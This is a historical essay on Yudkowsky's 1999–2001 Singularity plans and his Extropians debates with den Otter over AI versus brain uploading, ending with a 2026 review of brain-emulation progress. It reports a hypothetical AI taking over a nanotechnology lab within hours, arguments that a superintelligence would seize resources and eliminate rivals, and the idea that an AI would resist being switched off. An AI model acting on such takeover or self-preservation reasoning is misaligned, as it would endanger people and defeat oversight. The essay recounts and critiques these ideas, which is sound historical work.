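A non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final seed AI. Yudkowsky guessed that it needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to last three years. That would support one developer on Flare and Yudkowsky himself on Aicore. Early grants would come from foundations, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. He was extremely reluctant to run the institute because he thought he lacked a founder's personality and should be writing the AI.

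Yudkowsky had been preparing for this since at least September 1999, when he asked in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how the Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had incorporated and found their first funders. He added, "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know".

The public had a very small part in Yudkowsky's plans. In October 1999, *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how he hoped the Singularity would arrive. People around the world would already be donating their computers' spare capacity to charity on the eighth of each month. The institute would apply for January 2008's turn and announce an AI test in a press release that avoided the word "Singularity". At 9 a.m. Eastern time the AI would begin rewriting itself, visible on one screen in one room. An hour later it would take over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, and by 11 a microscopic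 machine it had made would be copying itself throughout the atmosphere. There would be "No time to panic" before the Singularity at 2 p.m.

By January he had dropped the worldwide computing day, because it gave regulators and protesters an obvious target, and planned to rent supercomputers instead. But he still thought the safest path depended on politicians not interfering, television producers not noticing, and "citadels of technophobia" worrying about something else. If governments did interfere, he wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground with anonymous contributors and encrypted code. He called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" a "somewhat moot" question because he doubted that the idea would stay quiet for long. He did not explain why, if it did stay quiet, a few programmers should be entitled to end human history on everybody else's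 behalf.

Yudkowsky worried about AI's effect on the economy before a new mind was built. He wanted the AI industry to speed up work on educational software and other applications that would help people adapt, and to avoid applications that would raise productivity fast enough to cause mass unemployment. Otherwise, he expected retraining to take too long, at least within the ten years he was planning for.

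### Navigation

In an appendix to the Plan, Yudkowsky explained how he had chosen this strategy over the others. He called the method "navigation" to distinguish it from futurism that only predicts. A navigator lists the possible futures, gives each a value, and estimates how likely each is under each available action. An action's value is the sum of each future's value multiplied by its probability under that action.

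To illustrate, he imagined one action with a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity and a 30 per cent chance of leading to a war fought with nanotechnology, and a second action with chances of 45 and 20 per cent. He did not say which was better, and the answer depends on how good or bad each outcome is, which he did not specify. Compared with the second action, the first raises the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of war by ten. If every other future has zero value, the first action is better only if a Singularity is more than twice as good as the war is bad.

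Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done the arithmetic. He relied on rough estimates and on rules derived from the formula, above all that a planner should care about how much an action changes a probability, whatever its starting value. His first rule was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently." Because he expected the world to end in a nanotechnological war if nobody intervened, he thought people should not be picky "at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. He doubted that it mattered whether a grown mind had started as "a baby human or a baby AI". Even if minds of human origin were likely to be nicer, he argued, their supporters should not sabotage AI, because a fight between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely.

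Yudkowsky's illustration treats "Singularity" as one outcome with one value, but den Otter objected that it might be two outcomes with different values. The previous July, Yudkowsky had said that he might as well flip a coin as guess whether superintelligences would be benevolent. If half of the Singularities in his example were disasters, the first action would lead to disaster of one kind or the other 55 per cent of the time, and the second 42.5 per cent. His figures were not a forecast, but whatever the figures, a planner has good reason to be picky if a Singularity can itself be the catastrophe, because making one more likely is then not clearly an improvement.

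To compare the routes, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its existing pace and none of the other technologies on his list intervened. He labelled these dates "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity", and put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought investment could close the ten-year gap between nanotechnology and AI, because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, but not the thirty-year gap between nanotechnology and uploading. This was why he chose 2010 as his target, which he considered the probable deadline rather than the most likely date for success.

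The dates make a good case against uploading, if one accepts them, but a weaker one against enhancement. Yudkowsky expected adults with brains altered for greater rationality by 2015, five years before AI, and headbands linking a brain to a computer in the same year as AI. He expected only people modified as children to come later, in 2030. He had told den Otter that enhancement was probably the easiest route technologically, but he promised readers of the Plan an explanation of why AI was easier. He may have meant different kinds of ease. Volunteers anywhere could legally work on software and test a change the same day, which was impossible with brain surgery.

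### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky was not confident that AI would win the race. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline looked increasingly like 2005, which he called "damned tenuous". The Plan therefore included fallbacks.

The first priority would be to get some people off the planet. He proposed designing space stations that could support life indefinitely and grow into a society of reasonable size. The designs would be ready in advance, so that somebody could launch the stations soon after nanotechnology arrived and before armies had it. He put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of individuals, including himself. If any intelligence survived in the Solar System, somebody would eventually write an AI, and there would still be a Singularity.

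Yudkowsky thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI for the powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The AI would compensate for poor judgement by searching far more options, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky remembered Deep Blue examining two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and concluded that it was about a billionth as smart as Kasparov. Deep Blue's real speed was nearer 200 million positions a second. If the design was ready, the dangerous interval would shrink to the time between the first nanotechnology and the first nanocomputer.

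This only partly answered his own forecast from the year before, in which somebody destroyed the world while the programmers were still debugging. Programmers can design software for a computer that does not exist, but they cannot run it to find the mistakes, so much of the debugging would still have to happen after nanotechnology arrived.

The next resort was enhancement, in which doctors would attach tiny devices to neurons and try every imaginable way to increase the brain's power. They would do this in the hope of producing somebody who could write the brute-force AI, or at least save humanity. Yudkowsky recognised that machines able to work safely inside a living body would be much harder to build than weapons and would probably come later. He also suggested a harmless kind of enhancement that could begin immediately, in which volunteers would watch their own brain activity on a scanner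 and learn to notice when they were rationalising. If some became reliably hard to corrupt, a desperate government might hand its nanotechnology over to them, though he thought the chance was slight.

The last contingency was a nuclear war, set off by the invention of nanotechnology or even the prospect of it. He expected some people to survive, perhaps in Australia, and to face the same race between AI and nanotechnology ten or fifty years later. The only way he saw to influence that race was to store knowledge about AI and computers somewhere it would last.

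### What the Singularity was for

Nearly all of these plans were about preventing extinction, but humanity's sake was not Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting to prevent it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading in a book of Vinge's that superhuman minds would take the world beyond human understanding. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his next was, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

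By December 1998 Yudkowsky had turned this into a philosophical position. In the exchange with Paul Hughes, he called the Singularity his "root supergoal", meaning something he wanted for itself rather than as a means to something else. He claimed to have reached it by a short chain of pure logic and challenged anyone to produce a shorter one. He distrusted the goals people are born with, because evolution had designed them for hunter-gatherers and to serve its own ends. He said a person who put survival first was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings", and he considered fun equally arbitrary as a goal. He suspected that correct goals existed, just as physical objects exist behind what people see, and that a greater intelligence could find them. Hughes would rather have become that intelligence than have it imposed from outside, but Yudkowsky said he didn't mind which happened as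 long as the intelligence existed.

Yudkowsky repeated this in July 1999, telling the list that his first allegiance was not to humanity. Den Otter asked whether he was willing to kill everyone on Earth, including himself, "to achieve...what, exactly?" A few days later, den Otter asked whether a "pure Singularitarian" was someone who wanted a Singularity for its own sake, as soon as possible and almost regardless of the consequences. Yudkowsky answered "Yep." Den Otter compared him to a man punching holes in a sinking ship instead of building a life raft. Yudkowsky liked the comparison but disagreed about the raft. He replied that humanity would sink whatever anyone did, so people should punch the holes "and hope we can breathe water."

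He was hopeful because he believed, as he told den Otter in the same message, that altruism was "the default state of intelligence" and that selfishness was a more complicated emotion that took work to maintain. By altruism he meant doing what was right, and he expected superintelligences to lose love, honour and the other feelings that make people cooperate. He could therefore expect them to be moral and still put the chance of benevolence at only 50 per cent, because a mind might discover that doing what was right did not include keeping people alive.

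In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what supporters had in common, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that even if people somehow knew that every superintelligence would exterminate them, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share. He thought dying to create something better was "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a war. He also suggested that if enhanced humans would come to agree with the superintelligence that they should die, perhaps it was right.

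Yet Yudkowsky did care about people. In the same text he wrote that 150,000 of them died every day and that he was working to stop it permanently. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until the Singularity. He much preferred a future in which everyone could keep growing in mind without end, and called one in which humanity was exterminated "significantly less attractive". He also insisted that Singularitarians share humanity's fate. They could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, but only if they believed it would exterminate them too. Someone who wanted to become the first upload and leave the rest behind was a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian. Den Otter had no wish to share humanity's fate, but he might fairly have asked whether other people had agreed to share the fate Yudkowsky was willing to accept for himself.

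### The Singularity Institute opens

In May 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) announced a new version of Yudkowsky's technical design with the claim that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In July, Yudkowsky and a married couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Brian Atkins signed his posts as the institute's director and Yudkowsky signed his as research fellow, which was close to the division of labour Yudkowsky had asked for.

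In a 2024 account of its strategy, the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. It dated its change of focus to about 2003. The account fairly explains why the founders were in a hurry, but it makes Yudkowsky sound more confident about the consequences for people than he was in 1999.

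He was confident about the strategy. In an exchange that Brian Atkins quoted that September, Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, asked him whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". He answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that analysis had shown this course to be significantly more promising than any other. The analysis in the Plan rested on estimates that he trusted to within an order of magnitude.

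The institute abandoned much of that plan almost immediately. In a note added after July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that most of it was obsolete. He said that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that a private team would develop the seed AI in three stages instead of working in the open. In January he had thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI and kept the old strategy as a fallback.

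The following January, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the main reason for the change was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers wired together. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power a human-level mind needed from 10^17 operations a second to between 10^13 and 10^14. A neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in one massively parallel step what a fast processor could do in a series of small ones. He pointed out that a spreadsheet would also need a huge parallel machine if each processor ran at 200 cycles a second.

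The slowness of neurons does not establish this by itself. A fast processor that runs the brain's parallel operations one after another still has to run all of them. It saves work only if some sequential method needs far fewer operations in total, and Yudkowsky offered no such method for vision, language or planning.

Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked for a write-up, evidence and preferably some peer review. "Where is the beef?" she wrote. Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it. He said he was not going to make a career out of the computing argument, and that his responsibility was to pick the best one available and make a guess. Nobody had written any code yet. Under his plan, the institute would first get tax-exempt status. He would then make the design detailed enough for highly intelligent engineers to start work, and the institute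 would raise the money to hire them.

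## Which technology would arrive first

In April 1998, a member of Extropians asked whether nanotechnology or uploading would appear first. Clemmensen thought nanotechnology would, because uploading needed much more computing power and major advances in neurophysiology, and many of the methods that members had discussed relied on nanotechnology to read the brain. By the summer of 1999, members were arguing about where AI belonged in that order and how many years separated it from uploading.

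On 23 July 1999, Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and that uploading would reach the average person in 2060. All four were CRNS dates, meaning they assumed no Singularity in the meantime.

Yudkowsky estimated that den Otter's plan for a simultaneous upload would require the technology of 2060. Den Otter would therefore have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

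Den Otter corrected these sums the next day. He expected the Singularity to follow immediately after the first wave of uploads, so only the date of the first wave mattered, which was 2040. That meant going 25 years without a nanotechnological war and 20 without AI, which he called "Still very hard, but feasible". He advised anyone who wanted a place in the first wave to get rich. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was plenty of time for nanotechnology to destroy civilisation if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed.

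Yudkowsky knew about that gap. On 1 August he wrote that it would be hard enough to get a technology expected in 2020 to arrive before one expected in 2015, and that his chance of success was "dropping into the 30s". Den Otter was asking him to get a technology expected in 2040 to arrive before both.

### Counting from the first assembler

Other members doubted that uploading would take so long once nanotechnology existed. Clark (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, expected uploading to be "pretty straightforward" by then. He also questioned whether twenty years would pass between the first upload and uploads for ordinary people. He noted that computers only large government agencies could once afford had become birthday presents for eight-year-olds in less time, and he thought nanotechnology would make almost everything either "dirt cheap or impossible".

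Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list with a scientific background, disagreed. In a reply under the same title, Leitl (1999) argued that even with nanotechnology, breeding a superhuman AI by artificial evolution would be much easier than making an upload. Nanotechnology would supply nearly ideal computers, which an evolved AI could use fully. Uploading would still require either preserving a brain with very little damage and scanning it destructively, or putting between a million and a billion tiny machines inside a living skull. Leitl thought this would be hard for people and trivial for an AI, but that the AI would probably have no interest in doing it for them.

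Den Otter found a contradiction in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky expected almost everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. On 5 August, den Otter asked how that could be true if uploading came 25 years after the assembler and supermarket uploading 45 years after it. He wondered whether progress would slow down in the next century and cause "an anti-singularity". He argued that if nanotechnology was that powerful, uploading might be feasible by about 2020, at the same time as AI, and there would be no reason to prefer the AI.

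Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, replied that the 2040 date excluded nanotechnology. If somebody did develop it, he would count from its arrival, in what he called "NRNS" time. He expected nanotechnological weapons after three months, spaceships after six months, and shields against accidental grey goo after a year. He expected a working lunar colony after two years, uploading after four, and uploading kiosks after about six. He didn't expect anyone ever to have a shield against nanotechnological weapons.

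He expected nanotechnology in 2015, so by these figures the first upload would come in 2019 and the kiosks in 2021. Yudkowsky had more or less accepted den Otter's date. In that case AI would presumably also arrive before 2020, because nanotechnology would provide much faster computers, but it could no longer be twenty years ahead of uploading.

The two sets of dates apply to different situations. The CRNS dates matter for getting something working before nanotechnology arrives, and on those dates AI has a large advantage. Once nanotechnology has arrived, they are irrelevant, and what matters is whether anyone survives the interval between the first weapons and the first upload, which was three years and nine months by Yudkowsky's figures. Den Otter expected people to escape into space during that time. Yudkowsky expected the United States government to confiscate the technology from Zyvex,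 a company trying to develop it, or Zyvex to hide it until it could fight the government and win. He foresaw a dictatorship or a war either way, and didn't see "where the lunar colonies would come from."

### The missing source for 2040

Yudkowsky had been using the 2040 date since at least June 1999. That month Brian Atkins, the institute's future director, said he would like to watch the Singularity from space, or at least send an uploaded copy of himself. Yudkowsky replied that the last estimate he had seen for real uploading was "one person, a Manhattan Project, and 2040 CRNS", and that uploading was ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch.

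On 1 August Yudkowsky told den Otter that the estimate came from a paper that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had written at Xerox. Den Otter looked up the paper, could not find the figure, and noticed that Merkle had left nanotechnology out of the calculation. Yudkowsky checked and wrote, "You're right. Interesting." He still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 for uploading without nanotechnology, but could not say where he had read it. Five months later, he used the same date in *The Plan to Singularity*.

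Merkle's *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) considers what it would take to map every connection in a human brain. It proposes cutting the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and imaging them with 1,000 electron microscopes over three years. Tracing the thinnest nerve fibres would require a resolution of 10 nanometres, which divides the brain into about 1.3 × 10^21 cubes. The microscopes would cost half a billion dollars.

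Computing was the expensive part. Merkle assumed 10,000 operations per cube, which would have cost about $340 billion with the chips of the time. But the price of computing was falling roughly a hundredfold every decade, so the same work would cost $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. He concluded that a project with about a billion dollars could map a human brain using the technology of 1999 to 2009.

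The paper's timeline favoured den Otter's position much more than Yudkowsky had remembered. But the paper described a map of the brain's wiring, which is not enough for an upload. Merkle wrote that a working model would also need the electrical behaviour of the synapses and cell membranes, and hoped that chemical stains would reveal much of it. Yudkowsky doubted that a wiring diagram would preserve even basic computational ability, and thought it would mainly give AI researchers a useful hint.

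Merkle had hoped for that too, because he was unsure how long AI would take without it. Researchers seemed no closer to giving machines common sense after decades of work, and he quoted Marvin Minsky's view that success might take 500 years or be just around the corner. Merkle thought analysing brains might be quicker than rediscovering the principles of intelligence. The paper Yudkowsky cited to show that uploading was far off expressed equal doubt about AI.

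### "Ten times better"

Yudkowsky argued from odds as well as dates, in an exchange preserved in his message of 28 July. He put the chance that den Otter would be among the first six people to upload at one in a billion, or six places among six billion people, and allowed 1 per cent as an extremely optimistic figure. He then took 10 per cent as an extremely pessimistic chance that AIs would be benevolent, and concluded that it was "10 times better to concentrate on AI".

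Den Otter saw no reason to limit the first wave of uploads to six people. He argued that most people had no interest in uploading, so a serious transhumanist would have a much better chance than 1 per cent. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed its user nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky said he would if the alternative was a 1 per cent chance of success.

The 1 per cent is Den Otter's chance of getting a place in the first wave, whereas the 10 per cent is the chance of a good outcome for everybody. Comparing them leaves out the possibility that he could miss the first wave and still live if the people in it were kind.

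Including den Otter's 1 per cent chance of a place in the first wave of uploads reverses the result. Suppose a place guaranteed his survival and the first uploads were as likely to be benevolent as an AI, at 10 per cent. His chance of surviving would then be the 1 per cent from getting a place plus 10 per cent of the remaining 99, or 10.9 per cent in all, compared with 10 per cent with AI.

Den Otter did at least estimate the personal and general chances of survival separately. He thought a mass upload would give everyone a better than 10 per cent chance, and those involved in the project up to 50 per cent. He gave no calculation for either number.

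Yudkowsky made a better argument in the same message. He wrote that slowing things down might make den Otter's outcome more likely relative to his own, but would also make the destruction of the planet more likely relative to both, "by a lot more". A technology's chance of turning out well does not matter if everyone dies before it arrives, and his ten-to-one ratio did not include that risk.

### Putting time into the odds

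The calculation that follows is this report's own illustration, and nobody in the debate made it. It treats success as an outcome for everyone and multiplies two chances:

chance of success = chance of surviving until the technology arrives × chance that it then goes well

Suppose nanotechnology arrives in 2015 and brings a constant yearly extinction risk *h*. The chance of surviving until year *T* is then e^(−*h*(*T* − 2015)). Waiting until 2040 for uploading instead of 2020 for AI adds twenty years of exposure, which multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−20*h*).

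Even if uploading always went well, it would have a lower chance of success than AI whenever e^(−20*h*) is smaller than the chance that AI goes well. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of going well, Yudkowsky's usual estimate, the threshold for *h* is ln 2 ÷ 20, or about 3.5 per cent a year. If the chance is 10 per cent, the threshold is ln 10 ÷ 20, or about 11.5 per cent a year. The table gives the overall chance of success at four levels of risk.

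| Yearly extinction risk | AI in 2020, 50% chance of going well | AI in 2020, 10% chance of going well | Perfectly safe upload in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 9% | 61% |
| 5% | 39% | 8% | 29% |
| 10% | 30% | 6% | 8% |
| 15% | 24% | 5% | 2% |

Both men could therefore have been reasoning sensibly from different beliefs about the risk. Yudkowsky called a nuclear or nanotechnological war "Damn near inevitable given enough time", and anyone who puts the danger at 15 per cent a year should prefer even a very unreliable AI. Den Otter pointed to more than fifty years without a nuclear war. If the yearly risk were 3.5 per cent, the chance of getting through fifty years would be only about one in six, so the record is some evidence that the risk is lower. But this assumes that nuclear weapons are a fair guide to nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky thought they were not.

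The result also depends on how safe uploading is. If uploading had a 75 per cent chance of going well and AI had a 50 per cent chance, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent a year. If the two were equally safe, any risk would be a reason to prefer whichever came first.

The gap between the dates matters just as much. If uploading came four years after AI, a perfectly safe upload would remain the better choice unless the yearly risk exceeded 17 per cent. If den Otter was right that both would arrive in 2020, there would be no extra wait, and people should choose the safer one. A better estimate of the gap could have changed the answer more than the arguments about selfishness and the meaning of life that he and Yudkowsky had for much of August 1999.

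The least realistic assumption here is that the risk stays constant. Yudkowsky expected the weapons within months of the first assembler, so most of the danger would come early. A world that reached 2020 would probably have survived the worst of it, and waiting until 2040 would add little risk. But an AI that arrived in 2020 would have come too late for the worst years. On Yudkowsky's view of the danger, AI had to arrive before nanotechnology to do much good. Yudkowsky (2000) made the case in those terms the following March in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, telling den Otter that a seed AI before 2015 was "a realistic possibility" and that uploading a thousand people together by then was not.

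### Finney's objection

In June 2002, when Leitl and Yudkowsky were arguing about how dangerous AI was, the cryptographer Hal Finney objected that they both took significant progress for granted when there was "little evidence that AI is on a successful path". His example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand, which Finney described as "massively failing". He knew that Yudkowsky believed he had a blueprint that could work within a few years, but as far as Finney knew, no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed it. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might all cause severe problems long before AI did.

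Finney's objection threatens the AI-first case more than den Otter's did. Den Otter had argued that uploading could arrive as early as AI. If Finney was right, AI might take as long as uploading, or longer, and would not have the early arrival that was supposed to make up for its risk.

Finney had been sceptical of technological forecasts for years. In January 1999, he noted that fusion power, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s, while the internet had changed the world without anyone expecting it. In October 2000, in remarks that Leitl quoted, he argued that superhuman AI could easily take more than twenty years because computer speeds might level off, software was improving slowly, and AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He also doubted that a program could start improving itself before it was cleverer than people. Ordinary human intelligence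 was evidently not enough to build an AI, he reasoned, or somebody would have done it already. He expected slow progress, with companies selling each improvement as it came. Leitl replied that this overrated intelligence, since evolution was "dirt stupid" and had still produced people.

Yudkowsky's predicted dates, meanwhile, had been getting earlier. In January 2001, Jim Fehlinger recalled that the expected date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky confirmed that his range went no further than 2020 and called 2025 "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. He attributed the change to his cheaper AI design and to nanotechnology advancing much faster than he had expected.

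Other members had the same impression of nanotechnology. One wrote in September 2000 that the average forecast for a basic assembler had dropped from more than twenty years in March to about twelve. Leitl replied, "Your average is not my average." Nobody had yet shown that such a machine could make all of its own parts with the chemical reactions available to it. The passage of six months can't explain an eight-year drop in the forecast, and Leitl's objection suggests that the drop wasn't due to a working device.

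### The forecasts in late 2026

Molecular assemblers still do not exist, and Leitl's question about the chemistry remains open. They had not arrived by 2015, Yudkowsky's date, or by the early 2020s, which Finney reported in 1999 as the consensus in FX, an online game in which players bet on future events. In the calculation above, the extinction risk from nanotechnology has so far been zero in every year since 2015, although other dangers remained.

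Transhuman AI did not arrive in 2020 either. The best language programs of that year could write fluent paragraphs, but nobody could rely on them for an afternoon's work. By late 2026, AI programs often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of work but still depend on people for direction. Whether or not that counts as transhuman, Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020 was off by years rather than decades, and was much closer than his 2001 estimate of 2008.

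Finney was right that neither Cyc nor Yudkowsky's blueprint was a successful path to AI. The programs that succeeded are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, without concepts designed by hand. He was also right that progress would be gradual and commercial. But the technologies he thought might come long before AI still lag behind it. Yudkowsky correctly expected AI to come before uploading, although one of his dates had no source and the method he expected to produce AI did not work.

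Uploading has made progress, mostly in very small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the causes inside it. A language model trained on someone's diary would not qualify. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

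Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several roundworms, each with a few hundred neurons, and of adult fruit flies. Models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how some of its neurons respond during feeding and grooming. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and includes some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Projects under way in 2025 aimed to map ten cubic millimetres. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) suggests that a complete mouse map might be possible soon, but that a human one is much further off.

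The largest human sample mapped at that level of detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. They estimate that a complete human map would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). At about a byte each, Merkle's 1.3 × 10^21 cubes come to 1.3 zettabytes, so his 1989 estimate of the amount of data was quite good, though he was wrong about when anyone could do the mapping.

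Cost explains part of the delay. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original roundworm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

A map would also leave most of den Otter's problem unsolved. To learn how neurons behave, researchers have to record them in a living animal. The best recordings by 2025 captured about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons at once, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. In mice, the most recorded at once was about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect comprehensive recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small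 animals how structure determines function, then using that knowledge to infer what can't be recorded in larger ones. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, or which details a faithful copy needs.

Computing power, the first obstacle Clemmensen named in 1998, has become less serious. By their estimate, a single modern graphics processor is fast enough to run a simplified model of a whole mouse brain but has only a fraction of the memory required. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and no map of a real person's wiring to work from.

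AI programs that trace neurons through stacks of images have replaced much of the human labour in brain mapping and are a main reason its cost has fallen. In 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that a high-fidelity upload would be impossible without a superhuman mind to help. Nothing so far shows that such help is necessary, but the work already depends on AI far below that level.

The order of arrival also reflects how many people chose to work on each technology. Den Otter had complained that AI researchers predicted AI would come first while their own work made that more likely, and that uploading could become the likelier path if some of the best of them switched to it. Yudkowsky answered that no number of them would be enough. The switch never happened, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI's lead would be stronger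 evidence about the difficulty of uploading if the two technologies had received similar effort.

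## Whether a mind that began as human would be safer

Waiting for uploading made sense only if an upgraded person would be safer than an AI. Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about this in late July and early August 1999, but they mostly discussed what any superintelligence would want, whatever its origin. Den Otter expected any superintelligence to be selfish, and Yudkowsky thought that reasoning by itself leads towards altruism, so on either view it matters little whether the mind was once human.

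### Selfish superintelligences

Den Otter's argument went roughly like this:

1. A mind has to survive to achieve or enjoy anything else, so a rational mind protects itself.
2. A superintelligence could do for itself whatever other minds could do for it.
3. Other powerful minds might attack it, and would use resources that it wanted.
4. It would therefore take control of everything it could and stop other minds, including people, from becoming rivals.
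5. Anyone who wants to live should therefore be among the first to become superintelligent.

More did not accept that other minds had to be rivals. He thought a superintelligence would see newly uploaded people as new trading partners. He wrote that if Africa became as rich and technologically able as Europe and the Americas, he would regard that as a massive contribution to the world's ideas and goods, not as a threat. He thought only an omnipotent being could do without others, and he considered omnipotence a religious fantasy.

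Den Otter replied that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to do without peers. If it got stuck on a problem, it could build more computing modules or try new ways of thinking, and it would have billions of years to find the answer. It could also delete any wish for company. He therefore put the value of peers at zero. He then lowered it to −1 because other superintelligences might want to destroy it and would certainly use up resources, and he concluded that a rational mind would limit their number. Yudkowsky wrote "No argument here," siding with den Otter against More on whether such a mind would need peers.

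More showed that powerful minds can gain from exchange, but not that they would always gain more from it than from taking. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because it frees her time for surgery. But her time is scarce, and the law stops her from taking the secretary's house. A superintelligence could copy itself to save time, and might get more from the land and energy that people use than from anything they could sell it.

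Den Otter's numbers are labels rather than estimates, and they don't account for the superintelligence's goals. A mind that wanted other people to flourish would put a positive value on them even if they had nothing to trade. Den Otter assumed that a superintelligence would not care about others and then concluded that it would be hostile to them.

Den Otter's argument also undermines his own plan. If peers are worth −1, each of his 6,000 uploads would want to be rid of the other 5,999. He expected them to compromise because they would be equally strong, but that would last only until one of them pulled ahead. He also claimed that altruists among the uploads would protect ordinary humans, although he expected a superintelligence to discard altruism as a habit of weak animals that had to cooperate. If altruism can survive the upgrade, then superintelligences are not all selfish, and a kind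 AI is at least possible. If it can't, the uploads will be no kinder than the AI. Yudkowsky made this point on 28 July, answering that den Otter's gloomy forecast "holds just as true for uploaded humans". The forecast gave den Otter a reason to become a superintelligence himself, but it gave no one else a reason to prefer him to an AI.

### Survival as a means

On 1 August Yudkowsky attacked the claim that survival comes first, which he restated as "For all goals G: Survival is a subgoal of G". A subgoal is something wanted only because it serves another goal. As a counterexample, he said that someone who wanted to maximise total human pleasure might quite rationally die in a raid on its enemies. He accused den Otter of moving from the claim that survival helps with most goals to the claim that it helps with all of them, then treating survival as an end in itself, and finally as the only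 possible end.

Yudkowsky said the same about power. If he wanted something done, it would help if someone who shared his goal became more powerful, but it did not have to be him. An AI that served his goals better than he could would be a good replacement, even if he did not live to see the result.

Den Otter offered a different justification on 5 August. He argued that people pursue goals because success feels good, so they really want pleasure, and staying alive is how to get the most of it. Someone unsure about the meaning of life should, he said, survive, enjoy himself and keep looking. He called this "God's waiting room". Yudkowsky had already objected that pleasure only indicates success. Someone who treats the indicator as the goal, he argued, might as well tamper with it, and could then install a second indicator to show how happy the first one made him. Den Otter answered that if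 he thought he was happy, that was good enough for him.

Yudkowsky was right that survival is not every mind's ultimate goal. But den Otter still had reason to fear AI, because survival and resources help with most goals, as Yudkowsky had conceded. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not be selfish in den Otter's sense, and might feel no pleasure, but it would make fewer paperclips if somebody switched it off. It could also make more of them by taking resources that people were using.

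AI safety researchers later named this idea instrumental convergence, and Yudkowsky became one of its best-known advocates. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016), he combined it with the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal to argue that AIs are "not automatically nice". Den Otter had reached a similar conclusion about AI from a much weaker theory. Yudkowsky's argument still gave no reason to prefer uploads, because an upgraded person with a strange enough goal would also have a use for other people's resources.

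### Altruism as the default

Yudkowsky's own position needed more than a refutation of den Otter's, because he claimed that altruism was the default for a reasoning mind. He argued that:

1. A mind can make choices before anyone gives it a goal, provided it assumes that some choices are better than others.
2. Nothing in this assumption favours the mind's own interests. Favouring them would take an extra assumption, which counts against it under Occam's Razor, the rule that simpler explanations are preferable.
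3. A mind without special machinery for selfishness would therefore try to do what is right, whoever benefits.

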